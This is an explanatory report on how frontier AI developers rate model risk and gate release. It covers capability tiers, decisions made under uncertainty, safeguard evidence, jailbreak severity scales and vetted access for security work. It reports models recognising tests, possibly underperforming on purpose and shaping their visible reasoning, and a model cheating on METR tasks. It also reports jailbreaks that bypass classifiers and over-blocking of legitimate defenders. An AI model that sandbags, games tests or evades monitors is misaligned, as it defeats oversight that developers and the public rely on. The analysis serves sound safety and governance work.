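Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than they could. In 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, placed an open-source agent in a sealed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, along with one of its operators. The agent was not trying to fail a test, but a model that was trying to do so would have had the information it needed.

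Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for deliberate underperformance by having a model grade 1,000 random transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reasoned that a model that held back would probably mention it at some point in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true of the models for which it matters most. Later results for Mythos 5.1 give his doubt some support. Monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, but the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what its visible reasoning contains, so a lack of incriminating remarks is weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

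### Deciding with the doubt that remains

An invented example shows how much doubt a negative result can leave. Before testing, a developer puts the chance that its model is in the High tier at 30 per cent. Its tests catch 80 per cent of models that belong in the tier and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those that do not. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | In the tier | Not in the tier | Total |
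|---|---|---|---|
| Tests flag the model | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Tests clear the model | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 690 models the tests clear, 60 are actually High, so a cleared model has about an 8.7 per cent chance of being High.

Whether 8.7 per cent is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is in the tier, L the loss from leaving such a model unrestricted, and C the cost of restricting a model needlessly. Leaving the model unrestricted has an expected cost of p × L, while restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Restriction is the cheaper choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

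p > C / (C + L).

If a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and the developer should restrict the model even though the tests cleared it. If it does only five times as much harm, the cutoff rises to 1/6, or 16.7 per cent, and the developer should not restrict the model. The decision changes at a ratio of 10.5. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about whether to restrict the model if they weigh the two harms differently.

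This explains why developers report that they "cannot rule out" a capability. A developer that restricts a model at 8.7 per cent thinks the model is more than ten times as likely to be outside the tier as inside it, but considers the remaining chance too serious to ignore. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its stricter safeguards were meant to prevent, and it released the model with those safeguards. OpenAI used the phrase about its model Astra before giving it a Critical rating. Google DeepMind uses the phrase in its definition of the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, so the developer's own uncertainty is enough to place a model there.

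Weak tests should make a developer more willing to restrict a model. If poor elicitation reduces the share of High models that the tests catch from 80 to 50 per cent, a cleared model has a 19 per cent chance of being High, which is above even the lenient cutoff of 16.7 per cent. The tests would have to catch about 90 per cent of High models to bring that chance below the strict cutoff of 4.8 per cent.

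The developer could also run a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, a second negative result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. But if both fail because the model refuses, or because nobody has found the right way to use it, the second result adds almost no information.

The rule simplifies the real decision by assuming that the restriction prevents the whole loss. With L at 20 times C and safeguards that prevent only half the loss, the cutoff rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, and the developer should no longer restrict a model with an 8.7 per cent chance of being High. Very large losses lower the cutoff. If L is 1,000 times C, it is about 0.1 per cent, and the tests in the example would have to catch 99.8 per cent of High models before the developer could clear a model. Hardly any test of a complex ability is that good, so the developer would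 restrict nearly every model it had seriously suspected, and outsiders could learn little from the rating about how capable a model is.

Anthropic has partly separated the rating from the restriction. It declined to give Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the CB-2 rating, but applied broader biological safeguards to both than it had to weaker models such as Opus 5. The cost rule can justify this, since the chance that a model is CB-2 may be well below half and still high enough to warrant extra protection.

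### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

A model's abilities can also change between tests. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds therefore have to give warning early enough to allow for progress before the next full assessment, and for anything that the testers failed to bring out. As a formula,

safety buffer = growth between tests + shortfall in elicitation.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's specialists think that a score of 80 on a 100-point test corresponds to the capability threshold. Scores rise by four points a month, the developer tests every three months, and a determined outsider could get five more points out of the model than the testers do. The buffer is 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 points, which puts the alert threshold at 63. A model that scores 62 today could reach 67 when used by such an outsider, and three months of progress would take it to 79, just below the capability threshold.

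If progress doubles to eight points a month, the buffer grows to 29 points and the alert threshold drops to 51. The developer could instead test every month, which would require a buffer of only nine points at the original pace. Google DeepMind allows for either testing more often or moving the alert threshold when progress makes its buffer too small. But a wider buffer sends more harmless models to the specialists for slow and expensive study.

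The formula's accuracy depends on its two estimates. The testers don't know how to get the missing five points, so they have to judge the shortfall from experience, such as how much users got out of earlier models after release. Growth is also hard to estimate because it can jump. The Decoder reports that two models of spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, departed so sharply from earlier trends in AISI's hacking tests that it became uncertain whether growth could be forecast reliably.

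Google DeepMind may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still far from the Critical level. This makes sense when a test turns out to be easier than the ability it is meant to measure. But it would also let a company in a hurry raise the threshold each time a model reached it, and an outsider who saw only the new threshold could not tell why it had been raised.

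### Three measurements that leave the tier open

Careful measurements can still leave a model's tier undecided. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could also be used to cause harm. The 153 participants attempted a series of real laboratory tasks, one group with AI models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group had done what, and independent judges assessed the results.

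About four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with AI completed the whole series, against about five (6.6 per cent) in the group without it. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

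If a developer counts a doubling of the completion rate as meaningful help, the trial is inconclusive. So few novices finished that a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is good evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, and against reading high scores in virology tests as proof that a novice could do the work. It can't rule out very large uplift from the much stronger models of 2026.

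METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some tasks, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
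| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, this would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly, so this method can make it look weaker than it is. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding those attempts removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust and turned to other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A developer with a threshold at 100 hours could have placed Sol above or below it using the same test runs, depending on how it counted cheating.

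AISI measured hacking ability with a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, and also finished a second simulation that no model had solved before.

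Ten attempts per version at the network attack are too few to establish that the apparent doubling in success reflects a real improvement. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and from about 26 to 88 per cent for the newer one. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of three or more successes. The newer version's success in the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

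Counting only completed attacks can also exaggerate the difference between models. Opus 4.6 scored zero because it never finished an attack. However, *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog pointestimate, notes that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, while the first Mythos version averaged 22.

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 per cent, although on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Both versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be dangerous even if the newer one is no better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specify in their hacking thresholds how often a model must succeed, so the committee would still have to decide the tier even if it knew the exact success rate.

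## What each tier requires before release

Developers set the requirements for each tier in different ways. In 2023, OpenAI capped the rating a model could have with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection for the model's weights at each of its Critical levels. Both companies also commit to judging, before release, whether the remaining risk is low enough.

### A cap on the rating after safeguards

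OpenAI's first framework (2023) allowed it to deploy only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below". Except for safety work, it could further develop only models that scored High or below. Testers were to run the same tests on each model with and without its safeguards, and the score without them determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights.

A cap is easy to check because anyone who saw the two scores could tell whether OpenAI had kept to it. However, a developer could lower the second score without making the model much safer. Wren, the invented model, solved 26 of 40 hacking exercises with its refusals switched off. With them on, it might solve one and drop to Low, but a user who found a way past the refusals would have the full ability again. OpenAI told testers to look for the "worst known case" in the safeguarded model too, but the score could only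 reflect the weaknesses they found.

OpenAI also suggested that a developer might lower a model from High to Medium by releasing it only to trusted parties. This doesn't fit OpenAI's definitions of the levels, which mostly describe what a model can do. Wren would solve just as many exercises if only 30 firms could use it. Limiting who can use a model reduces the risk, but repeating the capability test wouldn't measure that reduction.

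When OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, it called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It now assesses how well each safeguard works.

### A fixed table from tier to measure

Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+" for models at its Critical levels for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team that improves AI. The numbers refer to security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers from stealing a model's weights.

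Google created level 2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups to RAND's level 2. This may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, and a 24-hour incident response team. At level 3, Google may add measures that prevent anyone from gaining access alone, and at level 4 it may also isolate the weights.

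Google chose these levels by considering who would want the weights and how much damage a theft would do. The people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have modest resources, so Google doubts they could carry out a sophisticated theft. A state might well want a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects automated defences to limit the damage. The theft of a model that speeds up AI research would be more dangerous because the thief could use it to build stronger models. Google still stops at level 3 for such a model because it expects much of the speedup to come from surrounding systems, which a thief would not get with the weights.

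A table like this makes the requirement easy to look up, but Google's is not binding. Google DeepMind may accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate or decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The firmest fixed rule in either framework applies to Critical, the top tier of OpenAI's scale. If a model reaches Critical in any field, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the rule in April 2025. Because OpenAI writes the standard itself, it can end the halt without anyone else's agreement, and it set no minimum for what the standard must contain. It also did not say whether the halt covers only the model that reached Critical or also its planned successors.

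### A duty to judge the remaining risk

For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that also reviews capability tests, weighs the model's abilities, the harms they could cause, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's involvement, but the board can reverse it.

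Google DeepMind describes a process in which staff develop safeguards, test them, estimate the residual risk and repeat these steps as needed. The "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify further, must then find the residual risk acceptable before the company releases the model externally. After release, Google may revise the assessment in light of incidents and other monitoring.

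The table below combines all these rules. It uses OpenAI's rules from April 2025, which the company has said it is rewriting, and Google's from April 2026.

| Tier | Security of the weights | Internal use | External release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | High standard | No specific condition | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Allowed |
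| OpenAI, High in hacking | High standard | For large-scale use, safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Allowed |
| OpenAI, High in AI research | High standard | No specific condition | Only the general duty to minimize risk | Allowed |
| OpenAI, Critical in any field | Critical standard, still unwritten in April 2025 | Safeguards needed even if OpenAI plans no release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Halt until OpenAI has specified the standards, then only with sufficient safeguards |
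| Google, Tracked for weapons | A level Google judges adequate | No specific condition | Acceptable residual risk | Allowed if the weights are secure enough |
| Google, Tracked for stealth and situational awareness | A level Google judges adequate | For high-risk uses, acceptable residual risk | Acceptable residual risk | Allowed if the weights are secure enough |
| Google, Critical for weapons, hacking or manipulation | Level 2+ recommended | No specific condition | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case | Allowed if the weights are secure enough |
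| Google, Critical for AI research | Level 3 recommended for acceleration, level 4 for full automation | For high-risk uses, acceptable residual risk with a safety case | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case | Allowed if the weights are secure enough |

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment only for hacking, reasoning that a model with strong hacking skills might escape the systems that confine and monitor it. It does not require them for a model rated High only in AI research, although such a model probably does a lot of work inside the company. OpenAI partly covers this gap by listing a report on misalignment as a "potential response" when a High model can also carry out long harmful tasks without human direction.

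The companies differ most over models that could automate AI research. OpenAI would have to stop development at the Critical tier, whereas Google DeepMind could continue if it considered the weights secure. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Google DeepMind would still have to review the risk before high-risk internal use, which would presumably include using such a model to run its research.

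### What Google weighs, and why one tier can lead to different limits

Google DeepMind lists five factors that its staff could consider when estimating the residual risk of misuse. It does not say how much weight each should have.

The first consideration is how effective the safeguards are. Google gives the example of tests in which a model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to bypass its refusals reliably enough that attackers are unlikely to succeed.

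Google then considers the likelihood and consequences of people misusing the model, the model's abilities improving after the assessment, and someone bypassing or disabling the safeguards. If better software makes the model more capable a month after release, an assessment that was sound when it was made may understate the risk.

The scope of the deployment matters because a small private release may give far fewer people the chance to misuse the model than a public one. Google also considers the abilities and safeguards of models other companies have already made public.

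Finally, Google considers how often people have tried to misuse comparable models and how serious the results were. If attempts are common, the safeguards have to be stronger. This record is least useful for the first model to reach a level, because no model with those abilities has been public for people to misuse.

For AI research and misalignment, Google's list leaves out whether other companies have comparable models and adds the model's own propensities. The omission makes sense because an equally capable model elsewhere doesn't make Google's model less likely to undermine the people supervising it.

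Suppose Wren's developer has a second model, Heron, and rates both High. In this invented example, full help from either model raises the success rate of an attempted break-in by 2 percentage points. Heron is built into a popular app, so many more criminals would use it. Its safeguards are also weaker because the developer has had less time to test them.

| | Wren | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted break-ins a year by people with access to the model | 1,000 | 5,000 |
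| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Rise in success rate with the model's full help | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Extra break-ins a year | 2 | 40 |

If the committee accepts no more than 5 extra break-ins a year, it can release Wren to the public but not Heron. To release Heron publicly, the developer would have to cut the share of attempts that get past the safeguards from 40 to 5 per cent. Alternatively, it could give Heron only to vetted firms. If stolen accounts then led to 50 attempts a year, Heron would cause 0.4 extra break-ins a year, fewer than Wren would if released publicly.

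Google's second factor could also change the decision about Wren. If better tools tripled Wren's help, the extra break-ins would rise from 2 to 6 and exceed the limit. A careful committee would want a margin for such improvements, just as developers keep a safety buffer below a capability threshold.

### How developers judge safeguards sufficient

OpenAI collects the evidence in a Safeguards Report. Staff list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and match each with safeguards. For every safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and a score it must reach. They also estimate the residual risk and note important limitations. The report covers a specific deployment of a model, so OpenAI may need a new one if it releases the weights or lets users train the model further.

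To show that it has dealt with a path to misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get harmful help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that the people with access will not misuse it. One of these claims can be enough if it is strong. The company suggests different tests for each, such as measuring how much effort it takes to get past refusals, how quickly staff fix a known weakness, or how many accounts a banned user can open before anyone notices.

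The evidence is harder to interpret when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI would accept a claim that the model consistently acts on human values, supported by tests and by a lack of serious problems in past use. But a model that recognised tests could behave well in them and badly later. OpenAI also suggests stronger evidence, such as having testers train a hostile agent and check whether the monitoring catches it. This test is useful even if the real model is hostile, because it doesn't depend on that model behaving well.

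For a model at a Critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case in addition to its usual risk assessment. In a safety case for Wren, the developer might claim that public release will cause fewer than five extra break-ins a year, and break this down into claims about the number of attackers, the effectiveness of the refusals and the speed of the monitoring team. Reviewers can see which claim the conclusion depends on most and ask for better evidence for it. If monitoring after release shows that a claim was wrong, Google may have to revise the case, and material changes go back to the reviewers.

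Much of the evidence for misuse safeguards comes from adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

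Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 44 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon and 13 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The real chances are probably lower, because a defence that stops one attempt may also stop similar ones, and a developer may ban a user who keeps trying.

Testers can also measure the cost of an attack. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. It found no jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that worked across many requests and cost less than an estimated $14,000. That price would deter most casual users but perhaps not a criminal gang that expected to earn far more. Neither OpenAI nor Google specifies in its framework how expensive an attack must be before the safeguards are good enough.

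### A second scale, for jailbreaks

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3, that cover matters such as how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The final rating, from low to critical, reflects both severity and likelihood. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

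A shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks is useful because the number found is a poor measure of risk. One tester may find ten jailbreaks that each unlock one mildly sensitive answer, while another finds one that unlocks nearly everything. The second finding is much more serious, and a shared scale would let the testers explain why in terms other companies understand.

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again, it published an early draft of its own severity scale, which it had worked on with its partners in Glasswing, a project on AI and computer security. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), the company wanted to help businesses and governments discuss the risk when users get around a model's restrictions.

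A developer that adopts the Forum's scale will have two kinds of ordinal rating to consider before release, one for the model's capability and one for each known weakness in its safeguards. The levels have similar names but measure different things. A model in the High tier whose only known jailbreak is rated low could be safer to release than a Medium model with one rated critical. The developer would have to decide which combinations to accept, because the ratings don't determine this.

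Adding the 0-to-3 scores together can hide large differences in risk. A jailbreak scored 3, 3, 0 and 0 would get the same total as one scored 2, 2, 1 and 1, even if one of the zeros meant that hardly anyone could use the first. Judging severity and likelihood separately helps, although the result still depends on where people draw the lines between scores.

### How much the duty commits a developer to

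A promise to minimize risk "sufficiently" does little to constrain a developer that doesn't say how much risk is too much. One company could accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, and both could say they had kept the promise. OpenAI uses this wording for both High and Critical models. For Critical models the requirement starts during development, but the wording doesn't require OpenAI to be any more certain that the safeguards work.

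The lack of a stated standard also makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold, but it may summarise or redact it, and it decides whether a release needs outside testing. An outsider who learned that a jailbreak worked in 1 attempt out of 70 could argue that this was too many, but could not cite a limit that OpenAI had exceeded. Under the 2023 cap, releasing a model that scored above Medium would have been a clear breach, although OpenAI did the scoring.

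Developers have good reasons not to fix every measure in advance. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the relevant capability level, based on the threats at that time. A list of required refusals written in 2023 would have been of little use for a model that can run a long attack on its own. OpenAI likewise calls its published list of safeguards illustrative.

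A fixed measure may also be wrong for a particular release. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says developers commonly add safeguards when a model has crossed a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. A test version that only five outside evaluators can use may not pose that risk, even if the model has crossed the threshold. The Forum adds that companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders. A rule that blocked all help with hacking at High would make no allowance for those benefits.

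These are good arguments for leaving the choice of measures open, but not for leaving the required result unstated. Google already separates the two when it protects model weights. It bases its security levels on RAND's goals and principles but does not commit to RAND's lists of concrete measures, which it expects to change. A developer could set a similar goal for preventing misuse, such as promising not to release a High model if a skilled team with a month and $50,000 can find a jailbreak that works across most dangerous requests, or while a jailbreak rated critical remains unfixed.

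Such a standard would be imperfect, because the cost of a jailbreak is only part of the risk and the right figure would differ between biology and hacking. The developer would also have to revise the figure as attackers found cheaper methods. But OpenAI already has to choose a required score for each safeguard in a Safeguards Report. It could publish those scores before testing begins, or at least the ones that would not help an attacker.

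## Different limits for different users of one model

A developer can restrict some users of a model without restricting them all. Wren, the invented model, has the same High rating wherever it runs, but the public gets a version that blocks hacking requests and 30 security firms get one that doesn't.

Setting different limits for different users suits hacking because much security work is dual use, which means the same help serves defenders and attackers. A web server's owner and a thief may use the same words to ask for code that exploits a flaw in the server. Blocking the request stops the owner too, so the developer needs to know something about who is asking.

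### Sorting users and requests

Developers check the identity of anyone who wants special access and ask how they intend to use it. A classifier (a separate AI system that looks for signs of misuse) determines whether the main model may answer each request. Logs of past requests help staff notice an attacker who has split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The developer can then revoke the attacker's access.

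Together these controls produce a grid. This one, for Wren, is invented:

| Request | Anyone with an account | Individual with a checked identity | Vetted security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find mistakes in my code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explain how this malware works | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a working exploit for this flaw | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed, with a log that staff review |
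| Attack this network from start to finish | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed only on networks the firm has registered |
| Help me grow a dangerous virus | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Wren's High rating in hacking means that some rows need limits. Where to draw the lines between columns depends instead on how much each group needs the help and how well the developer can check who belongs to it. The last row stays blocked for every group because a firm's good record in network security is no reason to trust it with biological viruses.

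### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs the programme that most resembles such a grid. Daybreak has two levels of approval: Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red, for authorised attacks such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points). In November 2026 the levels unlocked the following:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
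|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol goes back to the standard refusals. OpenAI requires more trust in a user before it loosens the safeguards on its newer models, though it says it is working on giving Blue users the looser version of Astra.

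Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device that protects the account even if the password is stolen. Only businesses can apply for Red, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

OpenAI itself decides on each application, based on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity in general. A contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved users may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. They also have to switch Daybreak on, so a firm's ordinary work can continue under standard safeguards.

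### Anthropic's paired models

Anthropic started with a much simpler division, giving Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, most of biology or chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities into a competing one), a capable older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told of the switch.

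Anthropic can lift each set of safeguards separately. Its programme for biologists would give a small number of researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Anthropic selects the users, and it planned to expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government.

The two versions differ greatly in what a user can do with them. On Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked its responses, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

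A paired release therefore depends more on its classifiers than the release of Mythos Preview did. The public had no access to Mythos Preview, so an attacker had to obtain a partner's access. With Fable 5, anyone who opens an account can look for a way past the classifiers.

### Google's early access for defenders

Google gives trusted users early access through the Fairwind Program, which it launched in September 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program has more than 650 partners and that early access gives them time to strengthen their systems before attackers can use similar abilities.

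Organisations apply through Google's cloud sales teams, and Google reviews the applications. It checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. A partner may give access only to its own security teams, must track how they use it, and may not share or sell it.

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it offered these defenders and its internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that other users would get Argon later, starting with paying API customers and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan. Google was still adjusting the guardrails for that wider release using feedback from early testers.

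A head start is most useful to defenders who can act on it quickly. If a hospital needs six months to install a patch, a head start of a few weeks won't protect it.

### What the limits cost defenders

Security staff who haven't obtained special access are the legitimate users most likely to run into the blocks. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions triggered the safeguards, but that average includes people who never ask about security. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 sessions, 40 belong to security staff, and the safeguards trigger in 30 of those and 15 of the rest. The overall rate is 4.5 per cent, but the rate for security staff is 75 per cent.

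Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through and means a small jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It described the work as routine defence, but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding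 and debugging, so users lose some useful help even though, by Anthropic's account, attackers could get the same ability from other models.

Delays in getting access matter most during an attack. Responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly could not use frontier models during a security incident there. Incident response is hard for any classifier to judge because responders have to examine malicious code and work out what an intruder could do next. Applying for trusted access is little help to a team that first needs it during a break-in, so a developer would have to approve likely victims in advance or offer a fast emergency route.

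Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it uses the data only for safety and records every time an employee views it. Keeping the data helps Anthropic catch attacks spread over many requests, but a security firm may be handing over details of its clients' unpatched flaws.

### For and against vetting

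Vetting works best when a request's text reveals little about the user's purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wren receives 10,000 requests a week for working exploits. Large firms and small teams of defenders each send 4,950, and criminals send 100. After vetting, the developer approves the senders of 90 per cent of the large firms' requests, 30 per cent of the small teams' and 2 per cent of the criminals'.

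| Policy | Large firms' requests answered | Small teams' requests answered | Criminals' requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 4,950 | 4,950 | 100 |
| Answer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer vetted users | 4,455 | 1,485 | 2 |

Vetting stops 98 of the 100 criminal requests and allows 60 per cent of the defenders' requests. If the requests all read alike, a classifier using only their text could not tell the two groups apart.

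The two remaining requests may be more dangerous than they look, because a criminal with a vetted account faces fewer blocks than a member of the public. Criminals will also adapt by stealing accounts or bribing employees. Hardware keys make theft harder, but they don't stop employees from misusing their own accounts. A background check shows what an organisation has done, but it can't establish that the owner of each future target has consented to an attack. OpenAI forbids work on systems that a user has no permission to test, but it has to rely partly on what users tell it and what its monitoring detects.

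With vetting, the model in the example also answers three times as many requests from large firms as from small teams. Real approval rates may be very different, but several of the rules favour established organisations. Google's applicants need a cloud account team, and OpenAI's Red level is closed to individual applicants. A two-person consultancy may do excellent work but have less of a record to check than a bank.

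OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) acknowledges that too many defenders still lack frontier models, and offers to reach them through approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partners use the model on their customers' behalf, and the customers don't get direct access. A small hospital that can pay for the service could benefit without being vetted itself. A small security firm gains much less, because it now competes with partners that have a model it may not be able to get.

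The case for vetting users is still strong where the alternative is to block an ability for everyone. It is weaker where attackers can already get similar help from another model, because vetting then slows down small defenders without hindering attackers much. Developers could reduce this unfairness by publishing how many applicants they reject, how large those applicants are and how long decisions take.

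### Public bodies in place of developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose their own trusted users. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should decide who may use which systems.

Toh and Jain's proposal builds on two earlier ideas. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued for offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. In *The gradient of generative AI release* (2023), Irene Solaiman described release as a range of options from fully closed to fully open, each of which trades some control for openness. Both leave these decisions to the developer. Toh and Jain add a public authority and classify systems by purpose as well as capability.

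Under one proposal, Tier 1 is for learning and covers systems of deliberately limited ability, which anyone may use anonymously or download. Tier 2, for research and development, requires registration, identity checks and monitoring, which all become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier and is open only to vetted organisations with an accepted purpose. For these systems, the developer keeps full logs and can revoke access, and nobody may publish the weights.

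The authority would rate each system on four axes: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A system rated 2 for capability, 3 for autonomy, 2 for its field and 2 for its use would go into Tier 3. A developer couldn't lower the tier by calling the system educational, because a declared purpose can only raise it.

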